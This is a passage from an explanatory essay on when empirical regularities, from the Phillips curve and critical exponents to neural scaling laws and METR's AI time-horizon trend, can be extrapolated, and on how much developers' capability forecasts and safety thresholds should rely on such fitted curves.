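s = β × τ² / (σ² + τ²)

where β is how readily sellers would respond if they knew that the rise was in their own price alone. The variance of individual prices around the general level is τ², and the variance of the general level around what people expected is σ². If the general level becomes so erratic that σ² rises from τ² to 3τ², s halves, because sellers learn to put most price changes down to inflation.

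The economist would find no sign of either change in the original data. As long as expected inflation stays the same, its effect is hidden in the constant of the fitted line. Britain was on the gold standard from 1861 to 1913, which gave people little reason to expect lasting inflation. In Mitchell's terms, this was probably one of the conditions that kept the Phillips curve stable.

Lucas wrote that the fitted curves roughly forecast the first phase of the inflation of his time, but not the "adverse" shift that followed. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had already argued from theory that permanent inflation would not reduce unemployment permanently. The 1970s were not a clean test, because oil became much more expensive and Phillips had made an exception for import prices. Still, the theory of expectations gave economists a reason to think the curve might fail, which they could not have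 learned from the fitted curve alone.

Lucas concluded that a model's accurate short-term forecasts are no evidence about what a new policy would do. When a model's errors ran in one direction for a while, forecasters adjusted its constant, which kept the forecasts accurate while the underlying relation drifted.

He gave another example of a measure whose effect depends heavily on what people expect. An investment tax credit encourages firms to buy equipment. If they expect it to last only a year and then be gone for about five, they hurry to use it. By his rough calculation, the effect is then about 4.5 times as large as the standard estimate, which treated the credit as permanent.

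Lucas thought that economists could compare only fixed, publicly understood policy rules, since people would then know what to expect. Kocherlakota (2018), in *Practical Policy Evaluation*, points out that few policymakers get to choose between such rules. Lucas's critique also shows that a relation may shift, but not that the shift will be large, so economists still have to estimate its size.

Knowing about scaling laws may change how developers train neural networks, though it doesn't change how the networks learn. For example, developers may train smaller models on extra text to make them cheaper to run. These models depart from the simple curve of loss against compute, but Chinchilla's formula still covers them because it has separate terms for size and data. This makes the formula less exposed to Lucas's objection, just as including expected inflation makes a model less exposed than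 the Phillips curve.

### When the details do not matter

Sometimes physicists can show that a law will hold for systems that they know little about. If you heat a liquid in a sealed container, the liquid gets less dense and its vapour gets denser. At the critical temperature the difference disappears. This temperature is about 31 °C for carbon dioxide and 374 °C for water. But close to it, the difference in density follows the same power law in both:

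difference ∝ (critical temperature − temperature)^0.33

Each time a fluid gets ten times closer to its critical temperature, the difference in density between its liquid and vapor shrinks by a factor of about 2.1. As some magnets warm, their magnetism vanishes according to a power law with the same exponent, although magnets and fluids have almost nothing else in common. In this pattern, called universality, materials share an exponent but differ in their coefficients and critical temperatures.

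Van der Waals's equation describes ordinary gases quite well but gives the wrong exponent, 0.5. The right value came from the renormalization group, a method developed in the early 1970s. The method replaces small blocks of the material with their averages, works out the rules that govern the blocks, and repeats the process with larger and larger blocks. Near the critical point, most differences between materials shrink at every step. The exponent therefore depends mainly on the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the quantity that vanishes, so all materials that share both have the same exponent.

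The philosopher Robert Batterman argues in *The Devil in the Details* (2002) that we need a special kind of explanation for why different systems behave alike, one that shows their details make no difference. A detailed account of the molecules in carbon dioxide might explain its behavior, but not why a magnet behaves the same way.

So we can trust the exponent for a new fluid without knowing much about its molecules. But this trust depends on a good deal of theory, which identifies the features that matter. Without that theory, agreement among ten materials would be encouraging but would not show whether an eleventh belonged to the same group.

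Simon and colleagues see signs of universality in deep learning. For example, image generators with quite different designs produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. Different networks also seem to develop similar internal representations, although how similar they look depends heavily on the similarity measure. These are reasons to look for a theory like the renormalization group, but nobody yet has one that shows which details of a network and its training can be ignored.

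### The argument from precedent

Simon and colleagues also appeal to history. They name eight scientists, from Kepler and Boyle to Ohm and Planck, whose laws began as empirical regularities and only later received a deeper explanation. From this they draw the modest conclusion that deep learning will probably go on producing empirical laws. Elsewhere they go further, and extrapolate from the many similarities between deep learning and physics to a unified theory of how networks learn. Applied to neural scaling laws, the argument looks like this:

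1. Many important laws began as fitted formulas and were explained later.
2. Neural scaling laws are like those laws before anyone had explained them.
3. Neural scaling laws will therefore probably get an explanation too.

But the list includes only regularities that held up. It omits failures such as the Titius-Bode law, the doomsday equation, and Dulong and Petit's law of cooling. The success rate is 80% if science has produced ten regularities that once looked as good as these eight, but 8% if it has produced a hundred. We can't tell from the list which figure is closer, because people forget most failed formulas.

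Clauset's group tested a less selective sample of 24 supposed power laws and found truly convincing support for only one, although those were distributions and not laws relating two quantities. Simon and colleagues themselves warn that most measurable large-scale quantities in a network follow no simple law, or seem not to until someone plots them against the right variable.

The second premise is also doubtful. In 1801 a second newly discovered body had just matched the Titius-Bode law, and an astronomer could have expected someone to explain the law soon, as Newton had explained Kepler's. History also gives no guide to how long to wait for a derivation. Planck derived his radiation formula eight weeks after presenting it, while Balmer's formula took 28 years to derive. The Titius-Bode law still has no derivation after two and a half centuries.

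The best reply is to look at what is special about the new case instead of counting cases. Simon and colleagues make an argument of this kind about deep learning. Researchers know a network's design, its training data and the rule that adjusts it, and they can record every number inside it. Kepler, by contrast, did not know that gravity governs the planets' orbits, and Balmer knew nothing of electrons. Deep learning has no hidden ingredient of this sort and is difficult only because so many parts interact. Theorists have already solved some simplified networks exactly.

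This is much better evidence than the list of famous names, and it makes an eventual explanation quite likely. But knowing the basic rules does not guarantee a simple result. Simon and colleagues mention water flowing through a pipe. We can predict whether the flow will be turbulent from a single number, calculated from the pipe's width and the water's speed, density and viscosity, but working out the turbulent motion remains extremely difficult.

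Even if someone explains an empirical law, the explanation may not support extrapolating the curve. Physicists can now explain the Dulong-Petit law and Wien's formula very well, and the explanations include the conditions under which each fails. The argument from precedent concerns only whether someone will explain a law, which is a separate question from whether the law will hold at a thousand times the scale.

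### Trust with no mechanism at all

Norton's theory implies that we should trust a regularity only if some fact about its subject supports the inference. Thomas Kelly suggests that the natural way to attack the theory is to find people who reason well from past cases without knowing any such facts. *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* defends Norton against a later argument of this sort by Richard Dawid.

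It is hard to find a convincing historical example of someone projecting a law into new conditions based on its fit alone. Horrocks and Streete come fairly close, because they treated Kepler's third law as exact before anyone had a correct explanation of it. But they knew that the planets all circled the same Sun and had kept the same periods for as long as astronomers had records, and they used the law only for the planets Kepler had fitted it to.

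Newton's law of gravity suggests that a law can be trusted without a known mechanism. Astronomers used it to predict the return of a comet and the position of an unseen planet without knowing how one body pulls on another. They relied on its record across very different masses and distances. That record justified using the law in conditions of the same general kind, but astronomers could not tell from it that the law would be slightly wrong close to the Sun, where gravity is strongest.

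To judge whether a law will hold under a new kind of change, one needs to know something about what the law depends on, but this knowledge can be very crude and need not be enough to derive the original curve. The gaps between a spring's coils show that Hooke's law will fail once compression closes them, and the maximum human birth rate was enough to rule out the doomsday equation. Lucas needed only the idea that people eventually come to expect the inflation they experience.

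Researchers have good evidence about how neural scaling laws behave when a model gets larger and the training recipe stays the same, but they know much less about which parts of the recipe the exponents depend on. In Barkeshli's experiments, one change to the training set-up moved the exponent for model size from about 0.35 to about 0.5. With 100 times the parameters, the part of the loss that depends on model size would fall to 20% of its starting value under the first exponent and to 10% under the second.

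## How far should plans and safety decisions rely on a fitted law?

AI developers extrapolate loss curves to choose the size of the next training run. They also have to extrapolate to judge whether a future model could have a dangerous ability, such as helping someone develop a new biological weapon. A developer that trains a larger model because the last one was harmless is extrapolating too, even if it hasn't fitted a curve.

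| | Choosing the size of a training run | Ruling out a dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity predicted | Loss | What a model, or a person using it, could do |
| Distance from the data | Known, as a multiple of compute | Often unclear, because many abilities have no agreed scale |
| Cost of an error | Wasted compute | Possibly many deaths |
| When an error shows | Usually by the end of the run | Perhaps only when someone misuses the model |

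Even in the first case, some errors stay hidden. A lab quickly learns whether the loss matches its forecast, but not whether a different model would have made better use of the same compute. The rule that favoured very large models lasted about two years, until DeepMind trained Chinchilla.

Suppose a forecast has a 5% chance of being badly wrong. A lab that could lose $500 million of compute can treat that risk as an expected loss of $25 million and go ahead. The same 5% is far too high if the error could lead to a catastrophe. An investor needs the best estimate of what a model will do, while someone checking for danger needs the top of the plausible range.

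### The length of tasks that AI can complete

The best-known trend in AI abilities comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It tests agents, which are models that use tools and work through many steps. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures the agents' abilities.

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. This is the task's human time, t.
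2. The agent attempts each task six times. A program scores each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve to the agent's chance of success, p, which falls as tasks get longer: ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t
4. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which p is one half. The left side is then zero, so log₂ t = α/β.
5. METR plots the horizons against the models' release dates, with a logarithmic vertical axis.

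A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster, so the horizon is not the time an agent can work alone. The even odds of success are an average, and the odds on a particular task can be very different. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 1.5 to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

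No theory predicted that AI time horizons would grow exponentially. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that METR does not use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the growth is simply an observed pattern. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejected an S-shaped curve because growth had not slowed and because small changes in the data would greatly change the curve's estimated ceiling. This instability is a good reason to distrust any estimate of the ceiling, but it isn't evidence that no ceiling exists.

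METR first reported in March 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and refitted the trend. The yearly growth figures in this table are calculated from the doubling times.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Growth per year | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
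| Since 2019 | 196 days | × 3.6 | 196 days | × 3.6 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | × 4.6 | 131 days | × 6.9 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | × 10 | 89 days | × 17 |

The slope depends heavily on the starting date, and to a lesser extent on the tasks. The new tasks lowered the horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line steeper. (For the three oldest models, METR kept its old estimates.)

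METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

### What the horizon leaves out

The measurements are least reliable for long tasks. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. By May it warned that measurements of horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the latest doubling time, the gap between 12 and 66 hours is nearly nine months of progress.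 The November update has longer tasks, but most of their human times are still estimates.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in the human task times matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error could shift all the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the latest rate, that shift equals about four months of growth, so it hardly matters for a rough estimate of when AI will reach a given horizon. However, if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, the slope itself could be wrong.

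Equal steps on the graph also don't represent equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of under 4 minutes, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in 2025, had a horizon of an hour. Some of the apparent speed-up between them may come from using human time as the scale.

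The original tasks had clear instructions and answers that a program could check. In November METR added tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models did much worse on them. METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

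In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026) compares METR's trend with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the horizon for that work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, by Faisal's account. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. Naam got those estimates by converting a different index of AI ability into METR's units, so the exact ratios are doubtful. But METR itself warns that its tasks are tidier than most paid work and that horizons vary enormously between fields. Naam's figures are good evidence against applying the trend to everyday research, though they do not refute it on METR's own tasks.

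Another version of the measure grows much more slowly. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models that had to answer without writing out their reasoning. Under that restriction, models such as GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes, and the horizon had doubled only about once a year since 2019. A safety argument that depends on reading a model's reasoning should use this slower trend rather than the better-known one.

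### Arguments for and against

The main argument for using such trends is that waiting for a theory has drawbacks too. A theory can take decades, as it did for Balmer's formula. Companies have used fitted loss curves to guide very large investments, and OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's loss. Chip makers planned around Moore's law for decades without a theory to explain its pace.

People who refuse to extrapolate still have to expect something, and often they expect little change. That forecast would have been badly wrong here, because the horizon grew more than 600-fold from GPT-4 to the models of late 2026. The growth has also been fairly smooth. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had thought much more reinforcement learning might produce a sudden jump in 2025. Progress was somewhat faster than before, but he found no very large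 jump.

The main argument against relying on a fitted law is that a smooth measure, such as loss, can hide an abrupt change in something else. A dangerous ability may depend on several skills at once, so models could improve at most of them for years with little effect on that ability, then gain it abruptly when they acquire the last skill.

In December 2025, Garland drew a comparison with engineering rules that failed outside their tested range. Dulong and Petit's law of cooling failed in the same way.

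Developers' incentives and methods can also change. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answers, as it could for most of METR's original tasks, so the trend may partly reflect what developers found easiest to train. If they focus on other abilities or invent a different method, the old slope is a poor predictor of the new one.

These objections matter more in safety decisions than in investment. A company can recover from a training run that was too large, and will forecast better next time, but it may not get a second chance after wrongly concluding that a model is harmless. Fitted trends are therefore much more useful for warning of a danger than for ruling one out. A trend that points to a dangerous ability next year is a good reason to prepare, even without a known mechanism, but the developer still has to test the model if the trend points to no such ability.

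### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous abilities, ties one threshold directly to a trend. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the version in force since July 2026. Anthropic reaches the threshold when two things are true:

1. It observes, or expects, overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
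2. The cause is plausibly AI automating that research, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

A forecast can therefore trigger the threshold as well as a measurement.

METR estimated this speed-up in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Cotra, who works at METR but not on that study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Because the threshold lies inside METR's range, the estimate doesn't show whether Anthropic has crossed it. Outsiders can do little to narrow the range, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR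 found most informative.

Forecasters still reacted quickly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters moved to 2027 as the likely year when AI could replace a company's human AI researchers. One had previously given only a 50% chance that this would happen before 2029. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Von Foerster's population law relied on the same kind of feedback. The evidence for this feedback is better in AI than it was for his coalitions, but it still doesn't determine the shape of the curve or how long the feedback will last.

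For other dangers, Anthropic tests each finished model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 distinguishes two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

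The same document rates the risk from automated AI research as low, partly because the model was well below the level of Anthropic's own researchers and partly because its effect on the speed of research was "in line with current trends". The second reason is weak if the trend is exponential, because a quantity on such a trend eventually passes any fixed limit.

Anthropic also mentions a "wider safety margin" for the filters that block dangerous requests about cybersecurity, meaning that they block some harmless requests as a precaution. This margin is not an allowance for how much a model's abilities might grow before the next test.

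In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the tests of the next version and agrees that it had not reached the CB-2 threshold. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the test teams' reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5, but no report had scored higher than 3 out of 10 on feasibility. Mowshowitz expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses, and he is not convinced that these tests will detect such a step change in advance. He also asks what number would have triggered the threshold.

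His doubt is reasonable. The time saved nearly doubled while the plans remained impractical, so the increase was little help in predicting when they would start to work. A new way of using the model could also make the plans work without any change to the model.

### Safer ways to use a curve

Frequent testing keeps each extrapolation short, and the trend can help set the safety margin. Suppose that a 40-hour horizon would be dangerous in some field and that a developer tests its models every six months. At METR's fastest fitted rate, the horizon grows about fourfold between tests. If the developer allows another factor of 2.3 for errors in the human times, it should act when the measured horizon reaches about 4 hours. With monthly tests, it could wait until about 14 hours. Neither margin protects against a jump much larger than the trend implies, so the developer would still need to look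 directly for signs of such a jump.

Farmer and Lafond's error formula suggests that uncertainty in a fitted slope becomes the main source of forecast error once the forecast covers a longer period than the data. In January 2026, METR's slope since 2024 was based on two years of data, so this uncertainty would dominate any forecast beyond early 2028.

Forecasters should also publish their numbers beforehand, with a range. On 14 January 2026 Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By March, after the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, she wrote that her forecasts felt much too conservative. In November METR reported a horizon of a working week, or about 40 hours, which matches her 80th percentile, though on a different set of tasks. Because she published the range, anyone can see that her central estimate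 was too low and by how much.

A forecast is more useful if the forecaster specifies what would count as a break in the trend. In METR's January figures, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours and the doubling time was 131 days, which gives a forecast of 37 hours after a year. METR's range for the doubling time, 107 to 161 days, gives 26 to 57 hours, which includes the reported working week. But Opus 4.5's horizon could have been between 2.8 and 12 hours. Combining the extremes of both ranges gives 14 to 130 hours, which is too wide to reveal most changes in the trend. Better measurements of long tasks would make the trend easier to refute.

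Small errors also matter when they are consistently in the same direction. By August 2025, Greenblatt estimated the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days so far in 2025. New models were increasingly exceeding the seven-month trend well before METR published its steeper fit in January. Anyone tracking the residuals could have stopped relying on the seven-month figure during 2025.
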